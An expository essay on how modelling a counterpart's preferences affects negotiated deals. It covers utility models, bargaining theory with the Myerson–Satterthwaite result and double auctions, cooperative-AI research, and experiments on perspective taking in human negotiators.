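# Theory of mind in negotiation: how modelling a counterpart's preferences affects deals

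## Negotiation and theory of mind: the ideas needed

In a negotiation, parties with partly different aims try to reach an agreement that each prefers to having none. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and preferences to others and to predict their behaviour from them. It matters in negotiation because negotiators rarely know what the other side wants, so they guess from offers and talk, and act on the guess. Psychologists study how well people infer each other's preferences, computer scientists have worked on negotiating programs since the 1990s, and language models can now bargain on somebody's behalf.

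Suppose a bicycle shop owner is buying frames from a supplier, and they have to agree on a price, a delivery date and the length of the warranty. Her season starts in April, so frames that arrive in May are worth much less to her, and she would pay noticeably more to have them early. The supplier has finished frames in a warehouse and a loan to repay, so early delivery costs him almost nothing and the price matters a lot. Both would be better off with early delivery at a higher price than with May delivery at a middling one, but neither proposes it. She doesn't mention April because she expects him to charge for anything she admits to needing, and he keeps quiet about the warehouse because he expects her to ask for a discount on stock he is keen to sell. They haggle over price, get to delivery last, and may well settle on May at the middling price.

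### What a deal is worth

Price, delivery date and warranty are the *issues*, the separate points that a deal has to settle. A party's *priorities* are how much each issue matters to it, and researchers usually write them as numerical weights. The common way to get from weights to the value of a whole deal is *additive utility*. Score each possible result on an issue from 0 (worst for that party) to 1 (best), multiply the score by the weight of the issue, and add up:

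U(d) = w₁v₁(d₁) + w₂v₂(d₂) + … + wₙvₙ(dₙ)

Here d is the deal, dᵢ is its result on issue i, vᵢ is the party's score for that result, and the weights wᵢ sum to 1. Buyer and supplier each have their own weights and scores. Delivery has a large weight for her and a small one for him. The formula assumes that the issues do not interact, so no weighted sum can represent the preferences of a buyer who cares about the warranty only when the price is high. The assumption is still convenient, because anyone trying to work out the other side's preferences has only a fairly short list of numbers to estimate.

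On some issues the parties may want the same thing without realizing it. If both would rather ship the frames in one lot than in three, the number of shipments is a *compatible issue*, and one party can win a concession for agreeing to a single lot only if the other doesn't realize they both want it.

Each party also has a *reservation value*, the worst result it would accept, which depends largely on its alternatives. If another maker would sell the shop similar frames, the buyer has no reason to accept anything worse than that offer. The *zone of possible agreement* is the set of deals that give both parties at least their reservation values. If price is the only issue, the zone runs from the lowest price the supplier would take to the highest the buyer would pay. If the supplier's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, the zone is empty and both are better off without a deal.

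*Joint value* is the sum of what a deal is worth to both parties. Adding the two values requires a common scale, such as money or an experimenter's points, which is often missing in ordinary life. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of deals that nobody can improve for one party without making the other worse off, and defining it requires no common scale. The May contract is not on the frontier, because both parties would be better off with early delivery at a higher price. A deal on the frontier can still be very lopsided. Even if a contract leaves the supplier barely above his reservation value, there may be no way to improve it for him except at the buyer's expense.

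*Creating value* means raising the joint value of a deal, and *claiming value* means taking a larger share of it for oneself. Swapping an earlier delivery for a higher price creates value through a *trade across issues*, which negotiation researchers also call logrolling. Each side gives way on what matters less to it in return for what matters more. Beating the price down while everything else stays fixed only claims value. In practice the two are hard to separate. If the supplier learns that the buyer needs the frames by April, he can create value by offering earlier delivery, but he can also use her deadline to charge her more for it.

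### Theory of mind and its orders

The term comes from animal research by the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual account for humans, which is that people attribute beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge and emotions to others and can then reason about the world from their perspective, mostly without spelling the reasoning out.

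Researchers grade the ability by *order*, meaning how deep the reasoning goes. Three thoughts that the buyer might have about the supplier show the difference:

- Zero-order: "He has refused every price below 400 euros, so he will refuse 390."
- First-order: "He keeps coming back to the price because he needs the money now."
- Second-order: "He thinks I care only about price, so he will take my request for April as a bluff."

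The zero-order thought predicts the supplier's behaviour from his past behaviour, without attributing any mental state to him. The first-order thought attributes a goal to him, and the second-order thought concerns what he believes about her. *Logic in the Lab* (2013) defines zero-order reasoning as reasoning about facts of the world, and reasoning of order k+1 as reasoning that models somebody's reasoning of order k. A zero-order negotiator treats the counterpart, the other party in the negotiation, as a fact of the world that accepts some offers and refuses others.

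It is not settled how many orders of theory of mind people use. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, cite work in which people proved capable of at least seven levels of such recursion. Yet *Logic in the Lab* cites several studies in which both children and adults had trouble applying even the second order in games. Both can be true, since following a nested belief is different from using it to choose a move. It is also unclear why such a demanding ability exists. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, explore the suggestion that people need it for mixed-motive situations, which involve both cooperation and competition because goals only partly overlap. They tested this in a negotiation between software agents.

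A *counterpart model* is a negotiator's estimate of the counterpart's preferences, limits or likely next move. The technical literature calls it an opponent model, though it may help find a deal both sides like. The description of *ChargingBoul* (2025), an automated negotiating agent, separates preference modelling, which estimates which issues and outcomes the counterpart favours, from strategy modelling, which estimates how it will bid during the negotiation. Suppose the buyer has noticed that the supplier drops his price by two per cent every round. She can predict further cuts and decide to wait, but she can't tell from this pattern that he would happily deliver in March. For that she needs an estimate of what he wants, which she can use to work out how he would react to a package nobody has yet proposed.

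Dafoe and colleagues make the same point more generally. They argue that, in principle, an agent who understands another's strategy well enough needs nothing else to find and sustain cooperation, because the strategy specifies how the other agent would respond to any situation. In practice, agents can't learn this much from behaviour alone, because most games have far too many possible strategies to search, strategies are not observable, and agents may have reasons to disguise their own. Agents therefore often do better to look for the causes of behaviour, such as preferences, private information and beliefs.

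A negotiator can model a counterpart without sympathizing with them. *Agentic Large Language Models* ties projecting oneself into another's state of mind to empathy, and the two probably do occur together in friendship or marriage, but in negotiation either can easily occur without the other. The buyer can work out that the supplier has a loan to repay, feel nothing about it, and hold out for a lower price because he cannot afford to wait. She can also feel sorry for him and give way on the warranty, which he never cared about. The ability that matters here is *perspective taking*, deliberately considering what the counterpart thinks and wants, which does not require caring about the counterpart's welfare. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for classifying the abilities of AI systems, likewise lists theory of mind, negotiation and deception separately under social cognition,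 and an agent could be good at one and poor at the others.

### Why research on cooperative AI took up the matter

Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, argued for a field they called cooperative AI, which would study how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. One of their complaints was that machine learning had concentrated on games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, leaving no reason to cooperate. They believe most real situations have mixed motives. In their rough count, about 10 to 15 per cent of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research.

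They also separated two problems that are easy to confuse. Getting an AI agent to do what its *principal* (the person or organisation it acts for) wants is a "vertical" problem, which AI alignment researchers work on. Getting several principals with different interests to a good joint outcome is a "horizontal" problem. A purchasing agent that served the bicycle shop's owner perfectly would still have to negotiate with the supplier.

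The paper lists four abilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and laws. The first, understanding another agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, is also called theory of mind. A small game shows how it can benefit both sides. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, while Row is happy with either as long as they work together. If both pick C, each gets a payoff of 1. If Row doesn't know Column's preference and picks D for fear that Column will too, but Column picks C, Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. Had Row known Column's preference, Row would have predicted C and chosen it too, leaving both better off.

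Column has no reason to hide the preference in this game. Negotiation is harder because, as the paper acknowledges, agents whose interests conflict may have incentives to misrepresent what they want. Understanding others is often essential for cooperation, but it is just as essential for coercion, or getting something through threats or force, because it helps to know a target's weaknesses. The paper nevertheless hypothesizes that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative ability tend to make people better off overall. It argues that the direct effect of cooperation is by definition a gain for those who cooperate, and that mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train. This argument depends heavily on the gains being broadly distributed. If the buyer has an agent that reads suppliers well and the supplier has no such agent, he has no skill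 to cancel hers. The paper leaves open when the harms might outweigh the gains.

The call for papers for the 2020 *Cooperative AI* workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, listed "theory of mind and peer modelling" among its topics.

Five years later, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) restated the concern as a matter of risk in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They use "conflict" for any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, which includes wars and lawsuits but also two traders agreeing on May when April would have suited both better. One source of conflict is private information about how much each party values the possible agreements, what alternatives it has and what it believes. A party that lacks this information about its counterpart has to weigh the reward of a tougher demand against the risk of a refusal, and sometimes it will misjudge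 and lose a deal that both sides wanted. Hammond and colleagues cite a 1983 result by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that efficient trade between a buyer and a seller cannot be guaranteed when each is uncertain how much the other values the good.

They conclude that general advances in AI may not fix bargaining failures by default, because the cause is strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability. That seems right but incomplete, since the ability to infer preferences can supply some of what the other side declines to disclose. It may not do so for long, because a supplier who expects the buyer's agent to infer his preferences from his offers has a reason to make misleading ones.

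The other half of the concern is who gains. Hammond and colleagues expect that deploying agents able to exploit others could bring huge financial or political advantages, and that people with stronger agents may out-negotiate people with weaker ones. *Exploitation* here means using what one has inferred about a counterpart to leave it worse off than it would have been without the inference, so driving a hard bargain does not count by itself.

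### Three meanings of "better"

The claim at issue is that agents that infer a counterpart's preferences negotiate better. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls counterpart modelling arguably the most important part of negotiation. But "better" can mean reaching more deals, creating more joint value, or gaining more for oneself, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

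*More deals* means that the parties fail less often when a zone of possible agreement exists. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) supports the claim in this sense. Its method, which estimated preferences from both the numbers in the offers and the wording of the messages, led to more agreements than methods that used the numbers alone or a language model's direct guess. Agreement rates are easy to count but also easy to inflate, because an agent that gives way on everything will nearly always reach an agreement. When no zone of possible agreement exists, any agreement is a mistake for at least one party.

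*More joint value* means that deals lie nearer the frontier or give the parties more in total. Knowing a counterpart's priorities helps most here, because it shows which trades across issues are worth proposing.

A purchasing manager would probably take the word to mean *more for oneself*. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, explains that an agent that knows which offers its counterpart will accept can search among them for the one it likes best. Negotiators often keep that information secret for this reason. If price is the only issue and the buyer and supplier would have reached a deal anyway, learning the supplier's lowest price moves money from the supplier to the buyer without adding to the joint value.

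*Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a slightly different list of criteria for a good outcome: both sides win, the negotiation doesn't break down, and no one is exploited. The last criterion takes the perspective of the party whose preferences can be inferred. The same passage compares negotiation to poker and defines success as profiting from a counterpart's habits and weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with that criterion unless one specifies whose success is meant. A buyer who reads the supplier well could close more deals, raise the joint value of each and keep more for herself, but the supplier might still get less than he would have from a less skilled buyer. Joint value includes the supplier's result only as part of a sum, so an experiment has to report his result separately to show whether he gained.

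## How knowledge of the other side's preferences changes a deal

Knowing what a counterpart wants can raise the joint value of a deal, and it can also shift value from one party to the other. A numerical example shows the two effects separately. The bicycle shop's owner and her supplier have agreed on a price for the frames but not on delivery and payment terms. She wants early delivery and late payment, and he wants the reverse. Out of 100 points, she assigns 80 to delivery and 20 to payment, while he assigns 20 to delivery and 80 to payment. Each would reject a deal worth less than 40 points to them. They can settle each issue anywhere between the two extremes, and a party who gets half of what they want on an issue gets half its points.

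If neither knows the other's weights, the obvious compromise is to meet halfway on both issues. She then gets 40 points from delivery and 10 from payment, and he gets 10 and 40, for a total of 50 each. If they trade across issues instead, she gets the delivery date she wants, he gets the payment terms he wants, and each gets 80 points.

Now suppose the buyer knows the supplier's reservation value as well as his priorities. He will accept any deal worth at least 40 points to him, and she gives up the least by providing those points through payment terms. So she keeps all of the delivery issue and concedes half of the payment issue, which gives her 90 points and him 40. If she knew his reservation value but not his priorities, she could offer him 40 per cent of each issue, which is worth 40 points to him however he divides his points.

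| What the buyer knows about the supplier | Deal | Buyer | Supplier | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both issues split evenly | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| His priorities | She gets delivery, he gets payment | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| His reservation value | She gets 60 per cent of each issue | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Both | She gets delivery and half of payment | 90 | 40 | 130 |

Knowing the priorities is enough to create value. Knowing the reservation value lets the buyer claim everything above the supplier's walk-away point, but it creates no value. In the last row it even destroys some, because she takes 40 points from him to gain 10. That deal still lies on the Pareto frontier, and its joint value is 30 points higher than when both were ignorant. It looks like an improvement on those two measures alone, but the supplier has 10 points less than he had under ignorance, which makes it exploitation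 by the definition given earlier.

The even result in the second row depends on the buyer's restraint. Once she knows that he cares about payment, she can hold out for part of it, but she holds back because she doesn't know how far she can go. If she insists on three quarters of the payment issue, he is left with 20 and walks away. Experimental results differ on how well this uncertainty protects a negotiator whose priorities are known. In *Information exchange in negotiation*, Thompson (1991) found that joint outcomes improved even when only one member of a pair gave or sought information about interests, and that those who gave it did not put themselves at a disadvantage. But in the two experiments that Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues (1999) reported in *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations*, negotiators who revealed their preferences were worse off for it. Experienced negotiators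 also did much better than naive ones, particularly when the issues were competitive and the incentives large. The results may be compatible, since Murnighan and colleagues' model predicts that information will contribute to joint gain when the task consists mainly of opportunities to trade.

### Gains that need less than a full reading

The Program on Negotiation's *What is Logrolling?* slightly overstates what trading across issues requires when it says a negotiator must know the other side's priorities as well as their own. The buyer could offer the supplier either of two packages that are each worth 80 to her: all of delivery and none of payment, or three quarters of delivery and all of payment. The first is worth 80 to him and the second only 5, so he picks the first, and they arrive at the efficient trade without her guessing anything about him.

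Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, describe the same device for a company that negotiates with suppliers over several services. The company prices every bundle so that its own share of the total surplus stays constant, so the suppliers do best by choosing the bundle with the largest surplus. The device works only if the company has a good idea of the total surplus and can make offers on whole bundles. When both conditions hold, skill at reading preferences adds less than the table suggests.

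Negotiators need to know even less about each other to gain from a compatible issue, where both want the same outcome. Suppose both want a single shipment, which is worth a further 10 points to each. If each assumes that the other would prefer three, they may compromise on two and lose 5 points each. To avoid this loss, one of them only has to notice that they agree. Neither has to concede anything or know how much the other cares about each issue. Yet experiments with human negotiators have found that people miss compatible issues surprisingly often.

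Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, adds "nonspecific compensation", in which one party gets what it wants and gives the other something unrelated in return. This requires more knowledge than a trade between listed issues. The buyer might get both early delivery and late payment by displaying the supplier's brand in her shop window, but she would have to know that he cared about this, and she couldn't learn it from offers on delivery or payment.

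### A single price

If price is the only issue, the two sides cannot trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. Suppose the supplier would sell a frame for 360 euros or more and the buyer would pay up to 440. Every price in that range creates the same joint value of 80 euros.

Knowing the seller's limit can prevent a negotiation from breaking down. A buyer who makes a final offer of 350 euros, wrongly believing that the seller will accept, loses a deal worth 80 euros to the two of them together. Knowing the limit can also change how they divide that gain. If they would otherwise have agreed on 400 euros, the buyer can offer 361 and gain 39 euros at the seller's expense.

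Both sides gain from preventing a breakdown, yet they don't simply state their limits. Myerson (2007) showed why with a simple example in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $100 or $20 to a buyer, each with equal probability, and neither trader knows the other's value. Trade makes sense in three of the four combinations. A mediator asks both traders for their values and, where trade makes sense, recommends the price halfway between them.

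A seller who values the object at $0 and says so sells it for $10 to a buyer who reports $20 and for $50 to one who reports $100, an average profit of $30. If he claims that it is worth $80 to him, he loses the first sale but makes the second at $90, and his average profit rises to $45. So he lies, and a buyer who values the object at $100 has the same reason to claim $20. If both lie, they don't trade, even though they had the most to gain from trading.

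To remove the incentive to lie, the mediator has to make the false claim riskier. In the best plan that treats both sides alike, a trade between one eager and one reluctant trader has only a 5/6 chance of going ahead, at a price that leaves the reluctant one with no profit. The eager seller then expects $33.33 whether he lies or not. As a result, a worthwhile trade fails in one encounter out of twelve. If the mediator let those trades go ahead, lying would again be more profitable than telling the truth.

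### Why private information blocks deals

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under certain conditions no bargaining procedure can lead rational traders to trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The theorem assumes one buyer and one seller with a single indivisible object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only how likely the other's possible values are. The two values are independent, and every value within each trader's range is possible. The ranges overlap, so it is not certain in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Both traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain, and an extra euro is worth the same to them whether or not they end up with the object. Neither will take part if they expect to lose by it, and no outsider contributes money.

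The theorem covers even procedures nobody has thought of yet, because of what economists call the revelation principle. For any procedure, a mediator could ask the traders for their values and carry out the strategies they would have followed. If a trader could gain by lying to the mediator, that trader's original strategy could not have been the best one. Every procedure is therefore equivalent to one in which traders do best by telling the mediator the truth, so it is enough to prove that no procedure of that kind is fully efficient.

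Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception to their result, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then suits every pair that ought to trade, and nobody gains by lying. The exception disappears if intermediate values have even a small probability. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop their assumption that a trader's wealth doesn't affect how much the object is worth to them. They find that efficient trade is then possible if preferences don't respond too strongly to the private information.

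With two objects, whether efficient trade is possible depends on who owns what. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, show that it can be possible if each party owns one of two different assets that are worth more together than apart, such as two patents needed for the same product. Each party could then buy or sell, and the second patent is worth more to whoever completes the pair than to the party giving it up. If one party owns both patents, efficient trade is again impossible. For assets that can replace each other, efficient trade is possible only if one party owns both. These results don't depend on how well the parties can infer each other's preferences.

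How much is lost? Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a simple procedure, often called a double auction, in which buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. Suppose that both values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. In the linear equilibrium, a pair of straight-line rules from which neither trader gains by departing, a seller with value s and a buyer with value b submit

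seller's price = ⅔s + ¼

buyer's price = ⅔b + 1/12

A seller who values the object at 0.5 asks for about 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.7 bids 0.55, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 0.2 in total. In general, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25.

*Popular information*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' plain account of the 2007 economics prize, explains why neither the buyer nor the seller submits the true value. A seller who asks slightly more than the object is worth to her loses only sales that would have brought her almost nothing, and gets a better price on all the others.

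The rule eliminates 7/16 of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones. To find the loss in value, let d be the difference b − s. For evenly spread values, a positive difference of d has density 1 − d, so the expected gain from all worthwhile trades is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 32/192. Counting only trades where d is at least ¼ gives 27/192. The traders capture 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84 per cent, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better for these values. An outsider who wanted every worthwhile trade to happen would have to pay an average subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the expected gain from all those trades.

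The 84 per cent figure applies only to evenly spread values. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best procedure secures at least half of the possible gain however the buyer's and seller's values are distributed, and that for some distributions it secures barely more than half. Earlier work had shown only that the guaranteed share was between 0.317 and 0.736.

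### What full information would change

A seller who names one final price without knowing the buyer's value does best to set it halfway between his own value and 1. With the same evenly spread values, this captures 75 per cent of the possible gain, 50 for him and 25 for the buyer. If he knows her value, he can ask for just under it, so every worthwhile trade goes through and he gets practically all of the gain. Knowing her value therefore doubles his expected profit. Half of the increase comes from trades that would otherwise have failed, and half from gains that would otherwise have gone to the buyer.

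This is the single-price version of the bottom row of the table, and it assumes that people accept a very small share of the surplus when the alternative is nothing. Bochet and colleagues' laboratory results give reason to doubt that. Their subjects bargained by computer over three items, some of which were not worth trading, and could make offers at any time. Better information led to more agreements when the surplus was small. When the surplus was large, better information also encouraged people to hold out, risking a breakdown, and led them to disagree about whether a fifty-fifty split was fair. Fairness played no role when nobody knew the size of the surplus.

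In the same experiment, some subjects knew the total surplus but not which items to trade. They did nearly as well as subjects who knew everything, as long as they could make offers on bundles. If they had to price each item separately, they did about as badly as subjects who knew nothing. Knowing the total helped only because bundled offers let bargainers find out which items belonged in the deal.

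Theory also does not reliably predict which bargaining procedure people handle best. When values are evenly spread, sealed simultaneous prices should in theory capture 84 per cent of the possible gains from trade, compared with 75 per cent for a single uninformed offer. But *Efficiency of Alternative Bargaining Procedures*, a review of experiments on single-issue bargaining with private information, reports that simultaneous offers did worse in one-stage games than letting either side offer first.

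### The argument in four premises

The case that inference improves negotiation needs four premises:

1. A negotiator can infer a counterpart's preferences from its offers and messages.
2. The inference is accurate enough for the use the negotiator makes of it.
3. The negotiator acts on it, by making or accepting offers it would otherwise not have made or accepted.
4. The counterpart does not respond by hiding its preferences or misleading the negotiator about them.

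If all four premises hold, the negotiator should get better deals for itself. Joint value should also rise if the negotiator inferred the counterpart's priorities or a compatible issue, or if the inference prevented a breakdown. The premises don't imply that the counterpart gains.

The first premise may hold for priorities and fail for reservation values. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* estimates preferences over the issues but leaves reservation values to future work. That omission protects a counterpart less than it seems to, because an agent can also infer a reservation value indirectly. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* describes a popular technique that estimates the probability that a counterpart will accept any given proposal. A good estimate of that probability reveals roughly where the counterpart's reservation value is,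 even if the agent never represents it as a number.

How accurately a negotiator must judge the other side's preferences depends on what she wants to do. To propose the full trade in the example, the buyer needs to know only the order of the supplier's priorities. If she believes that he weights payment at 80 when the true figure is 55, the trade still gives him 55, which is more than the 50 he would get from splitting both issues. Errors matter much more when she tries to claim value. If his reservation value is 45 and she makes a final offer worth 40 to him, he walks away, and she gets the 40 that her own alternative is worth instead of the 80 she could have had. Rough inference is therefore more useful for creating value than for claiming it. Greater precision makes claiming safer for the buyer, so it may not benefit the supplier.

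The third premise is easy to overlook. A buyer who correctly works out both of the supplier's weights but then proposes to split every issue evenly gets 50, the same as if she knew nothing. An agent's answers about what its counterpart wants can support the first two premises, but they can't show that this knowledge improves the agent's offers.

The fourth premise matters most, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem already allows for inference. It covers procedures with any number of rounds and any amount of talk, between traders who draw every conclusion the evidence permits. Traders who are skilled at reading a counterpart still can't exceed the theorem's limit if the counterpart responds as a rational trader would. For example, anyone who knows the pricing rule of Chatterjee and Samuelson's seller can recover his exact value from his price by subtracting ¼ and multiplying by 1½.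 This does the seller no harm in a single sealed round, but he would have to stop using the rule if the buyer could see the price and then bargain further.

Myerson's mediator has the same problem. Its plan rewards honesty only if the traders report separately, with neither knowing how eager the other is. An eager seller who knew that the buyer was eager too would claim to be reluctant, since a 5/6 chance of $80 is worth more than a certain $50. When a negotiating agent does better than the limit under otherwise similar conditions, the most likely explanation is that its counterpart did not know how much it was giving away, or did not adjust.

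## What experiments with human negotiators found

Most people start a negotiation assuming that the other side wants the opposite of what they want and cares about each issue as much as they do. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, studied whether talking corrects this assumption. Drake (1995), in *To Err is Human*, describes the task. In it, 180 buyers and sellers negotiated the sale of a car and had to settle financing, delivery date, colour and tax rate, each with five possible outcomes. One side cared more about financing and delivery, and the other cared more about colour and tax, so a pair could do well by trading concessions across issues.

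The experimenters asked the negotiators at the start, after five minutes and at the end to guess what each possible result was worth to the counterpart. A seller whose payoffs for financing ran from nothing to $4,000 would typically guess that the buyer's ran from $4,000 to nothing in the same steps. Thompson and Hastie call this the fixed-sum error, and nearly everyone made it. Most of the learning about the counterpart's payoffs happened within the first few minutes, and negotiators who learned early earned more than those who learned late.

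In a companion chapter, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), Thompson and Hastie add that errors before the talks did not predict results, but errors after five minutes did. One reason may be that almost everyone starts out equally wrong, so the early errors vary too little to predict results. The finding suggests that a bad first guess does little harm if the conversation corrects it. It doesn't prove that accuracy caused the better deals, because a negotiator who asks good questions may learn faster and also bargain better for other reasons.

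### Missing what both sides want

The same negotiators often failed to notice compatible issues, and Thompson and Hastie found that this error was unrelated to the fixed-sum error. A seller can work out that the buyer cares more about colour than financing and still not see that they both want the same delivery date. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, describes a simulation by Thompson with eight issues, two of them compatible. 39 per cent of pairs failed to agree on the result they both preferred on at least one of those two. Many who did agree on it thought they had beaten the other side, so they did not learn that their interests matched and may have overestimated their own persuasiveness.

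Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments on agreements that are worse for both parties than another deal that was readily available. They found such agreements to be pervasive. Usually the parties had misjudged each other's interests, but some people settled for less even when they knew that their interests were compatible. Their correct inference did not improve the deal, because the third premise above, that a negotiator acts on what she has inferred, did not hold.

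The evidence that negotiators miss is often visible to an observer. In *They saw a negotiation* (Thompson, 1995), observers who sided with neither party were more likely than the negotiators to spot compatible interests. Among observers who took a side, high involvement made their judgements less accurate.

Assuming opposed interests can also distort how people read an offer. Bazerman describes a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to assess an arms reduction proposal. When the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56 per cent thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union, compared with 27 per cent who thought it favoured the Soviet side when the interviewer implied that it came from President Reagan. Some suspicion is reasonable, since knowing who made a proposal is informative, and a concession is evidence that the counterpart cares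 less about that issue. But people are wrong to conclude from this that the concession must be worth little to them.

Two changes to the setting reduced these errors without any instruction about the counterpart's point of view. In *Unfixing the Fixed Pie*, De Dreu, Koole and Steinel (2000) held some negotiators accountable for how they negotiated. These negotiators were less likely to keep believing that the two sides' interests were opposed, and they reached more agreements that used the available trades. In *Team negotiation*, Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team, because the parties exchanged more information and judged each other's interests more accurately. Teams did not get a larger share than lone counterparts, although both teams and individuals had expected the team to have the advantage.

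### Thinking like the other side, or feeling for them

In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (2008), Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues compared perspective taking with empathy, which they define as an emotional response to another person. All their participants were MBA students taking negotiation courses.

In the first study, 35 pairs negotiated the sale of a petrol station. No price alone was acceptable to both sides. But the seller wanted the money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, while the buyer needed managers to run the station. A lower price combined with a promise of work would suit both, if they discovered it. The pairs had 50 minutes, and 24 of them reached a deal.

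A week later the students filled in a questionnaire on how much they generally take others' perspectives and feel empathy. Pairs that scored higher on perspective taking were more likely to have found the deal, with a p-value of 0.050. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) Pairs that scored higher on empathy were less likely to have found it, but this result was not statistically significant. When Galinsky and colleagues analysed the two roles separately, only the buyer's perspective taking was linked to finding the deal. They suggest that the seller has to reveal personal plans for the deal to work, but that the buyer must ask about those plans and recognise their value.

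This is weak evidence by itself. The main analysis used eight predictors, including gender and five personality traits, to explain the results of 35 pairs, only 11 of which had failed. With so few failures, a different result in a handful of pairs could easily change the estimates. The students also rated themselves after the negotiation, and finding a clever deal may have led some to rate their ability to see both sides more highly.

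The second study was an experiment that used the same petrol station sale with 76 new pairs. Buyers in the perspective-taking group read an instruction to work out what the seller was thinking and the seller's interests and purposes in selling. Those in the empathy group read one about what the seller was feeling, and those in the control group focused on their own role. The sellers received neither instruction. In the control group, 39 per cent of pairs reached a deal, compared with 54 per cent in the empathy group and 76 per cent in the perspective-taking group.

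Perspective-taking pairs reached significantly more deals than control pairs (p = 0.01), but not significantly more than empathy pairs (p = 0.089). The groups were small, with deals in 9 of 23 control pairs and 19 of 25 perspective-taking pairs. If three of those 19 deals had fallen through, the difference from control would not have been significant on the same test. Sellers were happiest with how empathic buyers treated them, rating it 6.3 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for perspective takers and 5.0 for the control group.

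### Who got the extra value

The third study used a job negotiation between a recruiter and a candidate to show how the parties divided the gain, which a station sale that either succeeds or fails can't show. Seventy-three pairs negotiated eight issues. Their interests were directly opposed on two issues, including salary, and compatible on two others, including job location. The remaining four allowed trades. For instance, the bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, and these values were reversed for holiday time. The best possible deal had a joint value of 13,200 points.

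Only the recruiters received the instructions. The average results were:

| Recruiter's instruction | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Joint value | Pairs reaching the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider own role (control) | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12 per cent |
| Empathy | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22 per cent |
| Perspective taking | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40 per cent |

Pairs in which the recruiter took the candidate's perspective earned 1,189 more points of joint value than control pairs, in which the recruiter thought only about their own role. Recruiters got 705 of the extra points and candidates got 484, so both sides did better. The recruiter's share of the total hardly changed, rising from 50.3 to 51.2 per cent. Most of the value that perspective takers claimed was value the pair had created, so on average they did not exploit their counterparts.

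With empathy, the joint value was 750 points higher than in the control group. The candidate gained 1,173 points and the recruiter lost 423, although the recruiter's loss was not statistically significant. Galinsky and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that negotiators do best when they take the perspective of a counterpart who already feels empathy for them.

The firmest result is that perspective taking raised joint value (p = 0.007). Galinsky and colleagues also report that both recruiters and candidates gained significantly from the recruiter's perspective taking (p = 0.01 for each), but these separate gains are less certain than they look because the tests adjust each person's result for what the other person got. If one recruiter earns more than another while their candidates earn the same, the first pair must have a higher joint value, so the adjusted tests largely repeat the test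 of joint value.

Without the adjustment, the recruiters' advantage of 705 points is small compared with the variation among individuals, which had a standard deviation of about 2,300 points in each group. With 20 perspective takers and 26 controls, this difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The candidates' difference of 484 points is even less certain. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the pairs created more value, but much weaker evidence about how they divided it.

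### Does the instruction make people more accurate?

Galinsky and colleagues varied what negotiators tried to do but did not measure whether anyone formed a more accurate view of the counterpart, which the first two premises of the argument require. The control group is also a problem, because telling people to concentrate on their own role may make them negotiate worse than they would with no instruction. Finally, the experiments can't distinguish first-order from second-order reasoning, unlike experiments in which people play the trading game Colored Trails against programs.

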